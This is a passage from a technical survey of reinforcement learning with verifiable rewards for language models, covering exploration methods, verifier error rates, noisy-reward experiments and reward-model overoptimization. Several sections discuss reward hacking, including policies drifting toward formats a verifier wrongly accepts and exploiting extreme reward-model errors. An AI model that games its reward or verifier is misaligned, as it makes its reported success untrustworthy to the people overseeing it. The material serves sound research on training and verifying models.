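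For each problem, POPE tries several hint lengths and keeps the shortest one that gives the starting model at least one success. Half of the training prompts include the hint. The method was tested with a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on problems it had failed in all 128 attempts. POPE solved about 10% more of the hard training problems than standard reinforcement learning. On recent competition problems, the trained model reached up to 58% at pass@1 and 83% at pass@16, compared with 48% and 77% before training.

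With easier problems added instead of hints, progress on the hard ones levelled off sooner, much like the interference Cheng and colleagues observed. Rewarding the model directly for pass@k didn't help either, since that objective also gives no training signal unless the model occasionally succeeds.

The policy gets no hints at test time, so it has to carry over what it learned with them. Qu and colleagues explain that once the policy can finish a solution from an intermediate step, it only needs to reach that step by itself. Reasoning models also tend to revisit earlier steps, so a hinted rollout often gives the policy practice on the part the hint supplied.

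To test this explanation, they told the policy not to repeat or refer to anything in the hint. This made the hinted task easier to learn, and the policy solved more problems with hints, but its pass@32 without hints was lower.

### Correcting for the hint

Agrawal, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Context GRPO*, point out that hinted training maximises success on hinted prompts, which is a different objective from success on the original ones. They change the ratio to

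$$\rho=\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{token}\mid\text{problem, earlier tokens})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(\text{token}\mid\text{problem, hint, earlier tokens})}.$$

If the policy's success rate is $p$ without the hint and $q$ with it, an exact correction over whole responses multiplies the credit for a hinted success by $p/q$ on average, and the penalty for a hinted failure by $(1-p)/(1-q)$. If the hint raises the success rate from 0.1% to 50%, a success keeps 1/500 of its credit on average, and the penalty for a failure about doubles. A success that the policy could have reached without the hint keeps more of its credit than one that follows the hint closely.

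However, an exact correction makes the expected update equal to that of ordinary sampling without hints, which is close to zero when $p$ is small. In the example, half of the hinted rollouts succeed and each success counts for 0.002, which gives the same 0.1% as before. The correction can replace rare large signals with frequent small ones, but it can't increase the average signal.

The method Agrawal and colleagues train with is less strict because it corrects each token separately. If the factor of 1/500 is spread evenly over 1,000 tokens, every token keeps more than 99% of its weight. If three tokens account for all of it, each of them keeps about an eighth. Correcting per token no longer gives an unbiased estimate for whole responses, but it probably explains how the policy can still learn from hinted successes.

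The researchers trained Qwen2.5 models on 595 problems that the starting model had failed to solve in all 64 attempts. The table shows average pass@1 on three other sets of mathematics problems, without hints. The researchers implemented all the hinted methods themselves.

| Training method | 7 billion parameters | 3 billion | 1.5 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8 | 22.0 | 17.2 |
| GRPO without hints | 27.8 | 23.5 | 17.6 |
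| Hint at the start of the response | 28.4 | 23.4 | 16.4 |
| Hint in the prompt, as in POPE | 30.3 | 24.0 | 17.9 |
| Hint chosen during training | 29.5 | 22.7 | 17.5 |
| Hint in the prompt, with correction | 31.7 | 25.2 | 19.4 |

Two of the three uncorrected methods performed worse than ordinary GRPO on the smaller models, though these results come from one run each. Both still improved performance on the training problems. In the 3-billion-parameter model, choosing hints during training raised unhinted pass@1 on those problems to 4.7%, compared with 1.0% for ordinary GRPO. This gain didn't extend to new problems, as one would expect if the policy had partly memorised the solutions it was shown.

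With the correction, the 3-billion-parameter model scored only 1.3% on the training problems but did best on new problems. The correction did little for coverage. Average pass@16 rose from 49.6 to 51.4 for the largest model, the same as with POPE, and was slightly lower than with ordinary GRPO for the two smaller models.

### Smaller models as explorers

Outside rollouts can also come from a smaller model. In *Smaller Models are Natural Explorers for Policy-Level Diversity in GRPO*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model overtook the 8-billion-parameter one on AIME when both had at least 32 attempts. They argue that a smaller model differs consistently from a larger one and can follow a different approach to the end. A high temperature instead adds fresh randomness at every token, which can derail a long argument.

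Xu and colleagues have a frozen smaller model write all the rollouts at first, then reduce its share steadily to zero by the middle of training. The GRPO objective stays the same. Models in one family often learn from the same larger teachers, so the probability ratios are likely to be less extreme than for human text. Even so, when the small model supplied every rollout throughout training, accuracy rose quickly, levelled off and then fell. Xu and colleagues attribute this to the growing distance between the fixed small model and the changing policy.

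With a 1.7-billion-parameter explorer, an 8-billion-parameter model scored 23.8% on AIME 2024 and 61.5% on MATH-500, compared with 15.0% and 57.3% for ordinary GRPO. The smaller model's rollouts also take less compute to generate. To test whether variety caused the gain, the researchers filtered these rollouts until they were no more varied than the larger model's, and the AIME score dropped to 14.7%. The filter may also have removed unusual correct solutions, so this test doesn't fully separate variety from correctness. All the scores are pass@1, so they don't show whether the larger model could solve more problems given many attempts.

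### Branching from failed rollouts

A failed rollout may begin well. Suppose a policy reaches a promising intermediate step in 5% of its attempts and finishes correctly from there 10% of the time. Eight more attempts from the start have a 3.9% chance of at least one success by this route, while eight continuations from that step have a 57% chance.

In *Deep Dense Exploration for LLM Reinforcement Learning via Pivot-Driven Resampling*, Guo, Qiao and colleagues (2026) pick one point in each failed rollout and sample eight continuations from it. They favour later points, which ordinary sampling seldom reaches. A late point may come after a mistake that continuations can't recover from, so the method learns during training how often they recover from each depth and adjusts which points it picks.

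The policy writes both the beginning and the continuations, so there is no text from another source to correct for. Each continuation gets an advantage relative only to others from the same point, and its update excludes the shared beginning. The method changes how often the policy trains from particular points, so Guo and colleagues keep the continuation part of the objective separate from the ordinary GRPO part.

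On GSM8K, a model of half a billion parameters trained with the branching method reached 67.7% accuracy, compared with 64.1% for GRPO with 8 rollouts per prompt and 66.2% with 64. At pass@128, the starting model scored 91.4%, GRPO 88.4% and the branching method 92.9%. Sampling eight continuations from one point worked better than sampling four from each of two points.

### Varied prompts

Changing the instructions is a milder intervention. Lu and colleagues give every rollout in a group the same prompt template, so the advantages compare responses to the same instructions. Different groups in a batch use different templates, each with its own format reward.

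Without the format rewards, the model ignored the instructions, went back to free-form answers and collapsed after about 1,500 steps. In an example with three templates, the solutions had different formats but were mathematically similar, so varied wording doesn't guarantee varied strategies. Lu and colleagues report only pass@1, so their results can't show whether the model became able to solve more problems.

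### Distillation, and what counts as exploration

Distillation trains the student to predict the next token in a teacher's responses, so the student can learn from a solution without first having to sample it. Yue and colleagues, who found that RLVR narrowed coverage at large $k$, compared Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a version distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The distilled model's pass@k was well above the starting model's at every $k$ tested. They conclude that distillation can introduce reasoning patterns that the student lacked, though they tested only one distilled model.

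The drawback is that distillation requires a stronger teacher and usually a large collection of its responses. Cai and colleagues also warn that full-scale distillation can make a model forget earlier abilities. On-policy distillation, which DeepSeek used for V4, trains the student on its own responses, so it avoids the mismatch between the text the student learns from and the text it generates. The student can learn even from a group in which every response fails, because the teacher supplies a target at every token.

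Whether a method counts as exploration depends on where the choices that the policy would not have made come from. A student that copies a teacher's solution does not explore, even if it can solve more problems afterwards. With a hint, the expert supplies the start of the solution and the policy explores from there. When a smaller model samples solutions for a larger one, the smaller model does the exploring.

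Gains from teachers and hints are therefore weak evidence against the claim that reinforcement learning is bounded by the starting model, because the missing solution came from outside. The branching result is more relevant, since the policy generated all the text and still beat the starting model at pass@128. But the lead was only 1.5 points, for one very small model on grade-school problems.

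## Verifier errors and what the model learns from them

Finding a rare solution helps training only if the verifier accepts it. A wider search also produces many more wrong responses, some of which the verifier may accept. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong responses that it accepts, and the false-negative rate (FNR) is the share of correct responses that it rejects. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of a false negative, in which a rule-based checker rejects 12/36 because the reference answer is 1/3. Accepting a program with a bug that no test covers is a false positive.

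The effects are easiest to work out when both rates stay fixed and the policy has not learned to trigger the errors.

### How errors weaken the signal

Suppose the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. Let $r$ be the true reward, 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward that training observes is then

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{observed reward}\mid r]=\text{FPR}+J\,r,\qquad J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}.$$

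If a response's true reward $r$ is 1 when it is correct and 0 otherwise, its average observed reward is $\text{FPR}+Jr$, where $J=1-\text{FPR}-\text{FNR}$. Across all the policy's responses to a prompt, the average is $\text{FPR}+Jp$, where $p$ is the policy's success rate. Subtracting this baseline leaves $J(r-p)$, which is $J$ times the advantage under a perfect verifier. The separate FPR term cancels because it appears in both averages. With an FPR of 2% and an FNR of 10%, $J$ is 0.88, so mean-centred training keeps 88% of its signal on average.

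$J$, known in statistics as Youden's index, is the verifier's acceptance rate for correct responses minus its acceptance rate for wrong ones. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom et al., 2026) shows that the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is positive, probability moves towards correct responses. If $J$ is zero, as when a verifier accepts 70% of both correct and wrong responses, the reward gives no direction. If $J$ is negative, the verifier accepts wrong responses more often than correct ones, and training makes the policy worse.

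The scaling by $J$ is exact for Dr. GRPO. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) shows that for standard GRPO, the signal is also multiplied by the true standard deviation of the rewards divided by the observed one. On hard prompts, false positives make the observed rewards much more spread out than the true ones, so GRPO loses more of its signal there.

### When correct responses are rare

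If the policy solves a prompt 1% of the time and the verifier's error rates are the same, then out of 10,000 responses, 100 are correct and 9,900 are wrong. The verifier accepts 90 of the correct ones and 198 of the wrong ones, so only 31% of the rewarded responses are correct.

In a group of 16 wrong responses, the chance that the verifier accepts at least one is $1-0.98^{16}$, or 28%. A lone false acceptance gets the same advantage as a lone correct response, 3.87, the largest possible in a group of that size. About 63% of the groups that appear mixed on this prompt contain no correct response. Dynamic sampling keeps these groups because it checks only whether the rewards differ.

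The table applies the same error rates to prompts of different difficulty. The last column gives the FPR at which half of the rewarded responses would be correct, with the FNR still at 10%.

| Success rate | Correct share of rewarded responses | GRPO signal kept | FPR for an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 88% | 90% |
| 10% | 83% | 85% | 10% |
| 1% | 31% | 52% | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 4% | 19% | 0.09% |

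Searching harder prompts therefore requires a verifier with far fewer false positives. Reducing false negatives improves precision much less. At a success rate of 1%, eliminating them raises the share of accepted answers that are correct from 31% to 34%, while halving the false-positive rate raises it to 48%.

Training can still improve the policy when most rewarded responses are wrong. The verifier accepts each correct response with 90% probability and each wrong response with 2% probability, so a wrong response that becomes more likely after one mistaken acceptance usually becomes less likely when the policy produces it again. This requires the verifier's errors to be random. If it accepts the same wrong response every time, training keeps reinforcing that response.

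### Measured error rates

Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of verifier errors and found that the direction of the errors depends on what the verifier checks and who built it. Rules that compare final answers mostly err by rejecting correct answers. On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers they accept are correct, but they accept only 86% to 93% of correct answers, and on general science questions only 35% to 58%. An audit of 226,000 rejected responses found that 38.5% were correct and had usually been rejected because of differences in language, format or notation.

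How often these rules make errors depends heavily on their settings. Four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same set of rewritten answers, all mathematically equivalent to the reference. When the reference was 10,000 or larger, one configuration also accepted answers that were off by one.

Unit tests tend to err by accepting incorrect programs. The original tests for MBPP, a set of basic Python problems, passed 15.3% of the programs that a more extensive set of tests rejected. On inspection, only about half of those programs were wrong, so the extensive tests had wrongly rejected the rest. Tests written by a language model can also be too strict. In one set of tests for software repairs, 61.9% were defective and rejected the reference solution.

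Language models used as judges usually accept too much, with some exceptions. The first two rows below are measurements by Cai, Wang and colleagues, as reported in the survey, and the others are from El Mansouri and colleagues. The last column applies each pair of error rates to a prompt with a 1% success rate.

| Verifier and task | FPR | FNR | $J$ | Correct share of rewarded responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
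| Rule-based checker, MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 | 100% |
| Language-model judge, MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 | 2% |
| AceMath-7B-RM, GSM8K | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 | 23% |
| Llama3.1-8B-ORM-Mistral-Data, GSM8K | 21.6% | 32.4% | 0.46 | 3% |
| RM-Mistral-7B, programming | 53% | 23.3% | 0.24 | 1% |

The judge and AceMath-7B-RM have similar values of $J$, but on a hard prompt the precision of their rewards differs by a factor of about ten, so $J$ alone is not enough to choose a verifier for difficult problems. El Mansouri and colleagues also made their wrong answers by changing numbers in correct ones or inserting bugs, and a policy's own mistakes may be harder to spot.

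What counts as an error depends on what the designer wants to reward. A final-answer checker is right to accept a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning, unless the aim is to teach sound reasoning. *ContextRL* (2026) used a reward model with extra context to look for such cases during the training of a multimodal model, and identified them in 8.9% of about 230,000 responses.

### Training under random errors

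Rad and colleagues tested the predictions about $J$ by training a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 10,239 programming problems. They used groups of 8 and no KL penalty, ran each setting five times, and randomly flipped the verdicts on individual responses. The model's accuracy before training was about 12.8%.

| $J$ | FPR | FNR | Accuracy after 1,410 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
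| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.2% |

The change in direction at $J=0$ is clear. Rad and colleagues also predict that random errors slow training without changing its outcome, so at $J=0.5$ the policy should need roughly twice as many steps to end up in the same place. The runs were too short to test this, since the noisy ones were still behind when they stopped.

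The two runs at $J=0.3$ suggest that false positives do more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues connect this to their formulas for the last stage of training, but those formulas predict the opposite, that errors die out faster when there are no false negatives. The standard deviation of the observed rewards explains the result better. At a success rate of 12.8%, it is 0.19 with only false negatives and 0.44 with only false positives. GRPO divides by this standard deviation, so its average update is about 2.3 times as large with only false negatives. Above a success rate of 50%, the average update is larger with only false positives.

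This could also explain why *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* found that false negatives lowered accuracy faster than false positives did. Its experiments used Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters on GSM8K, where even a model of the smaller size can solve more than 60% of problems after training. Which error is worse probably depends on how often the policy already succeeds.

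In the same experiments, more rollouts per prompt did not close the gap caused by verifier noise. This is a practical warning, but it does not directly test the "rate, not fate" prediction, which is about longer training. Extra rollouts reduce the variance of each update without making the average update larger.

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested noise tolerance in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*. They trained Qwen2.5-7B using PPO with no KL penalty, and flipped the rewards for all four rollouts of randomly chosen questions. With rewards flipped for 40% of questions, $J$ is only 0.2, but accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.02%, compared with a peak of 75.85% without flips. Training failed when rewards were flipped for 50% of questions, which makes $J$ zero.

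Much of this gain did not depend on checking answers. When Lv and colleagues rewarded phrases such as "First, I need to" and ignored the answer, the same model peaked at 70.21% before declining as its responses grew too long to finish. Correct verification therefore added about 5.6 points over the phrase reward, and flipping the rewards for 40% of the questions lost 3.8 of those points.

Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant of noise. Its accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero when rewards were flipped for 30% of questions, although $J$ was still 0.4. Lv and colleagues attribute this to weaker reasoning ability. PPO may have contributed, because it has no group baseline. If all four responses to a question are wrong and the flip gives each of them a reward of 1, PPO can reinforce all four, whereas GRPO would give them all zero advantage. A weak model gets all four responses wrong on many questions,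 so this collapse may not occur with GRPO.

### Flipping groups and flipping single responses

Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, used GRPO to train Qwen3 8B on MBPP, with 16 rollouts per prompt and no KL penalty. The reward was the fraction of three unit tests that a program passed. When they flipped the results for whole groups, average validation reward late in training stayed within 1 point of the clean runs at noise rates up to 20%, and within about 2 points at 30%. These averages come from a few runs on 90 problems, and the 95% interval at 20% noise includes losses of up to 2.9 points.

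Verifier errors that flip every reward in a group are especially mild for GRPO. A flip reverses the sign of every advantage in the group, so at a flip rate of $\varphi$ each response's expected advantage is $1-2\varphi$ times its error-free value. If every response in a group is wrong, the rewards are still equal after a flip, so the advantages remain zero and the group contributes nothing.

Flipping the verifier's verdicts on single responses creates false successes in groups where every response is wrong. At a flip rate of 10%, 81% of all-wrong groups of 16 would appear mixed. Flipping 10% of single responses lowered the best reward for Qwen3 8B from 0.900 to 0.864, compared with 0.891 for whole-group flips. The ranking was the same for GLM4 9B. Most of the single-response settings had only one or two runs, but the results fit the arithmetic and contradict Lv and colleagues' expectation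 that single flips would do little harm. Real errors probably fall between single-response and whole-group flips, since Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between errors within groups of eight.

Plesner and colleagues also replaced the tests with language models that predicted whether each test would pass. The policy's best reward was 0.871 with a 30-billion-parameter verifier and 0.704 with a 4-billion-parameter one. Both verifiers recognised more than 90% of the correct results, but the smaller one was less precise.

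This fits the view that precision matters, though each result comes from one run and the two verifiers judged different policies. A separate experiment with unequal error rates can't settle the question either, because it applied each type of error to a whole group. Making only one type of error gives every response in that group the same reward, so exchanging the two error rates leaves the distribution of advantages unchanged.

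### Why a KL penalty leaves a lasting loss

The prediction that noise affects only speed assumes there is no KL penalty. With one, noise shrinks the reward for moving away from the reference model but leaves the penalty unchanged. Under raw rewards, the expected difference between a correct and a wrong response falls from 1 to $J$. At the optimum, the reference model's odds of success are therefore multiplied by $e^{J/\beta}$ instead of $e^{1/\beta}$, the same result as raising the KL coefficient from $\beta$ to $\beta/J$ without noise.

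Suppose the reference model succeeds 1% of the time and $\beta$ is 0.2. The optimal policy succeeds 60% of the time with a perfect verifier, 45% with $J=0.88$ and 11% with $J=0.5$. Longer training doesn't recover the difference, because the reward and the KL penalty balance at these success rates. With $\beta=0.001$, as in DeepSeek-R1, the optimal policy would succeed close to 100% of the time even at $J=0.1$, so verifier errors lower the optimum substantially mainly when the penalty is strong.

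El Mansouri and colleagues prove a similar result for repeated GRPO updates. With noise, the policy settles at a strictly lower success rate than it would without noise, but still a higher one than the reference model's. Rad and colleagues find that the penalty also limits the damage from a misleading verifier. When $J$ is negative, the policy's success rate settles below the reference model's instead of collapsing completely.

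In the experiments by El Mansouri and colleagues, which used a KL penalty and Dr. GRPO, random flips lowered scores by 0.2 to 30.7 points. The largest loss was for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at $J=0.1$. The penalty can't account for all of the loss, because the runs had a fixed length and left out clipping. Gupta and Joshi note that restoring clipping in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points.

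### Errors that recur on the same question

Random flips vary each time a question is sampled, so they can average out, but a faulty test or a wrong reference answer causes the same errors every time. If the reference answer is wrong, the verifier rejects every correct response to that question and accepts any response that makes the same mistake. $J$ is then zero or negative for that question, even if it is close to 1 for the dataset as a whole.

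*Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) studied this case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on wrong answers taken from the model's own mistakes. Accuracy was 8.5% to 10.0% lower than with correct labels. It was also no better, and up to 5.6% worse, than when the model was rewarded only for putting an answer in a box. Gupta and Joshi report that the drop across five benchmarks grew steadily from 1.5 points with 10% wrong labels to 9.8 with all labels wrong. These results conflict less with the more optimistic studies than it appears from their titles, because the studies tested different kinds of error.

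Recurring verifier errors don't always harm the policy. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter programming model on 250 MBPP tasks, once with the original tests and once with a stricter set. Both versions used the same five random seeds, settings and amount of computation. Gupta and Joshi report that the original tests raised the training reward by 8.37 points, but accuracy on held-out tasks was practically the same. Even in runs of 800 steps, the policy did not learn to produce more of the incorrect programs that passed the tests.

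### The dispute over random rewards

Researchers at the University of Washington found large gains from rewards that ignore the response. This was surprising because such rewards have a $J$ of zero, so the model should learn nothing from them. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* reports gains of more than 15 points on MATH-500 for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Gupta and Joshi give the gain as 21.4 points with random rewards and 29.1 with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025.

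One explanation for gains from random rewards is that clipping holds back rare tokens more than common ones, so updates could favour the model's existing habits. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing code, a habit associated with correct answers in that model but not in others. Clipping can't explain gains in a run with one update per round of sampling, because it never takes effect there.

Another explanation is that the model had seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a new benchmark that neither model could have memorised, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Exploration vs Exploitation* gives a third explanation. It argues that the bias from clipping is too small to carry a signal and that strong models, including some outside the Qwen family, can improve under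 random rewards.

The studies used different prompts, models and clipping, so their results are inconclusive. Memorisation explains why the gains were so large on one old benchmark, but not why other model families improved. Random rewards also failed to help in other experiments with Qwen models. Accuracy rose by only 0.6 points in the programming runs at $J=0$, and training failed in the PPO runs with half the questions flipped. A study of verifier noise on Qwen2.5-Math and MATH-500 needs a comparison run with random rewards, because a gain over the starting model doesn't show that the verifier contributed to it.

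### Correcting for known error rates

If the error rates are known, the trainer can replace each observed reward with

$$\hat r=\frac{\text{observed reward}-\text{FPR}}{J}.$$

With a false positive rate of 2% and a false negative rate of 10%, an accepted response gets a reward of 1.114 and a rejected one gets −0.023. Averaged over the verifier's random errors, the reward is exactly 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one.

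Standard GRPO cancels this correction, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undo any shift or rescaling of the rewards. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the observed standard deviation with an estimate of the true one. Under Dr. GRPO, the correction only multiplies every advantage by $1/J$. Since they used one pair of error rates for the whole dataset, this is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the KL penalty. They do not report an uncorrected run with those two settings adjusted to match, which would be the natural comparison.

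One study estimated the error rates of existing reward models on 20% of the training data. With Dr. GRPO and AceMath-7B-RM, correcting for these errors raised a 1-billion-parameter Llama model's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.52% to 59.21%. Gains in programming were at most 1.5 points.

The results for standard GRPO are harder to interpret. With one reward model, accuracy was 76.47% without correction, 72.82% with only the rewards corrected and 79.12% with the standard deviation corrected as well. The first two methods should produce the same advantages, so the 3.65-point difference between them probably reflects variation between runs. That difference is larger than the 2.65-point gain from the full correction.

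Cai, Wang and colleagues offer a version that needs only the false-negative rate, which the trainer can estimate by sending about 10% of rejected responses to a small second verifier. Gupta and Joshi report gains of 1.2 to 2.8 points over an ordinary rule-based reward. The method failed on wrong labels taken from the model's own mistakes, even when given the true error rates, because those errors depend on the question.

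Corrections of this kind restore the average size of the signal but cannot identify which acceptances are false. On the prompt with a 1% success rate, 69% of the rewarded responses are still wrong. Repairing the verifier or its data reduces the errors themselves. In the MBPP study, fixing the 18 worst sets of tests removed about half of the false positives.

Correcting false negatives can add false positives. TinyV, a method that Gupta and Joshi review, uses a 1.5-billion-parameter model to recheck responses that a rule has rejected. It improved accuracy by 2.6 to 2.8 points, but its own false-positive rate is unreported. Suppose a rule accepts 90 of 100 correct responses and none of 9,900 wrong ones. If a second verifier recovers the other 10 correct responses but also accepts 1% of the wrong ones, it adds 99 false positives, and about half of the rewarded responses are then wrong.

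## Reward reliability as the policy moves

Treating a verifier's error rates as fixed is a simplification, because training changes the responses it judges. Suppose a verifier accepts every wrong response in one unusual format and rejects all other wrong responses, and 1% of the starting model's wrong responses use that format. If training raises that share to 50%, the false-positive rate also rises from 1% to 50%, even though the verifier is unchanged.

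Testing the verifier before training can easily miss such a format. If it appears in one in 10,000 of the starting model's responses, a check of 1,000 responses has about a 90% chance of missing it. A run with 5.3 million rollouts, as many as R1-Zero's, would include about 530 examples even if the format never became more common.

Learned reward models have a related problem, because selecting for high scores selects both for quality and for errors in the response's favour. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work out the case in which true reward and error are independent and normally distributed. If both have a mean of zero and the same variance, a response that scores 3 has an expected true reward of 1.5. Training would then produce half the improvement that the scores indicate, but further training would never make the policy worse.

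True reward falls only if the errors behave differently. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better throughout that data, for example, the model may keep scoring longer answers higher well after extra length stops helping.

### How true reward rises and falls

Human judgements are too expensive to collect at every stage of training, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. It labelled 100,000 pairs of responses. The researchers trained proxy reward models, ranging from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these labels. They then optimised a GPT-3 policy with 1.2 billion parameters against each proxy and used the gold model to measure the true reward.

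They tried best-of-$n$ sampling and PPO, the latter without a KL penalty. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the true reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}=d\,(a-b\,d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}=d\,(a-b\ln d).$$

The constants $a$ and $b$ are fitted separately for each method. Broadly, $a$ governs the early gain and $b$ the later loss. To find the peak of the reinforcement learning curve, set its derivative, $a-b\ln d-b$, to zero. This gives

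$$d^*=e^{a/b-1},\qquad R^*=b\,d^*.$$

With illustrative values of $a=0.5$ and $b=0.2$, the peak is at $d=e^{1.5}$, or 4.48, which is a KL divergence of about 20 nats.

| KL divergence in nats | True reward |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.72 |
| 9 | 0.84 |
| 20 | 0.90 |
| 50 | 0.77 |
| 100 | 0.39 |
| 148 | 0.00 |
| 200 | −0.42 |

The curve is fairly flat near the top. Stopping at 9 nats would still give 94% of the best result, but continuing to 148 would lose the entire gain.

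Larger proxy reward models had a smaller $b$, while $a$ hardly changed in the reinforcement learning runs. In the example, reducing $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises its height from 0.90 to 1.55. A better reward model therefore gives more accurate scores and can also support much more training. More preference data also helped, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the smaller one but peaked at almost the same KL.

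Reinforcement learning used far more KL than best-of-$n$ for a similar amount of optimisation, so a KL distance that is safe for one method isn't necessarily safe for the other. Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given distance but didn't measurably improve the true reward. The penalty acted much like early stopping, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

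The researchers chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, about 6 nats, and it correctly predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$, about 10 nats. But the gold model is itself a stand-in, so the curves don't capture any difference between what human labellers choose and what they actually want. The experiments also used PPO, so the fitted constants shouldn't be carried over to GRPO.

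### Preference data and the safe distance

The same curve shape has also been found in other settings. Direct alignment methods train a policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's judgements as the measure of quality. The formula's error was half that of a quadratic curve.

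Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how the best achievable result depends on the amount of preference data. They prove that, if true rewards are normally distributed, the gain is at most

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \ln(1+2pM)\}},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the true reward, $K$ is the KL divergence, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of possible responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons cover at most $2M$ responses, and the best of that many random draws is only so good. With 300,000 comparisons and $p=1$, the data term is 13.3 nats, and moving further than that can't raise the bound.

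They tested the effect of the amount of data with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 billion to 4 billion parameters. As the number of comparisons, $M$, rose from 600 to 300,000, the peak true reward closely followed $\sqrt{\ln M}$. For the smallest proxy, $\ln M$ fitted almost equally well, so the exact form of the growth is less certain than its slowness. Under the bound, this 500-fold increase in data raises the ceiling on true reward by only about 40%.

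Aouad and colleagues recommend increasing the KL budget in line with $\ln(pM)$. Their experiments used best-of-$n$ and a reweighting of sampled responses, and did not train a policy. Reinforcement learning uses KL much less efficiently than these methods, so 13 nats would be a poor budget for a GRPO run.

In the second GRPO stage of DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek used preference rewards only in the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking. At 512 rollouts per step, the reward models scored about 205,000 responses. The KL penalty would have offered little protection over a longer run, because at a coefficient of 0.001 even a small scoring error could eventually outweigh it.

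### When a small KL is no protection

Even a very small KL divergence can allow a large rise in proxy reward if the reward model sometimes makes enormous errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves this for heavy-tailed rewards, where the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential.

Suppose the chance that a response from the starting model scores above $t$ is $1/t^3$, so only one response in $10^{18}$ scores above a million. A policy could produce such responses 0.01% of the time and otherwise behave as before. Those responses score 1.5 million on average, so the policy's average score would be about 150 points higher, but its KL divergence from the starting model would be only 0.003 nats. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same KL divergence could raise the average by at most 0.08.

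If those extreme scores are errors, the policy is no better than before, since 99.99% of its responses haven't changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after the adage that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

The proof shows that such policies exist, but not that training would reach them. A run with 5.3 million rollouts would almost certainly never sample a response that has a probability of $10^{-18}$. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on how training proceeds.

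They also found little sign of heavy tails in practice. The scores that two open reward models gave to sampled text were mostly consistent with light tails, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. A search for high-scoring text found a sequence with a score of 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33. The sequence was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average score by only 0.02. The search covered only a tiny part of the possible text, so more extreme errors may exist.

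A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't produce heavy-tailed rewards. For other rewards, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives some protection, because it stops any advantage in a group of 16 from exceeding 3.87, however extreme the score. Dr. GRPO leaves out the division, so it has no such cap.

Another option is to change the penalty. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) replaces KL with Rényi divergence, a related measure that can penalise large increases in the probability of rare responses more heavily. The paper proves that a fixed limit on Rényi divergence bounds the rise in proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, but this doesn't guarantee better responses.

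Light-tailed errors alone don't prevent over-optimisation. Kwa and colleagues prove that true quality keeps improving as the KL penalty weakens if reward errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, and if quality has no upper limit. Independence is the doubtful assumption. A reward model might be exact for very good and very bad responses but make large random errors on mediocre ones. Its errors would average zero at every level of quality, yet the highest scores would go almost entirely to mediocre responses, because very large errors would be more common than equally high true quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that some dependence between error and quality explains the decline Gao and colleagues observed.

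### False positives that a policy can learn

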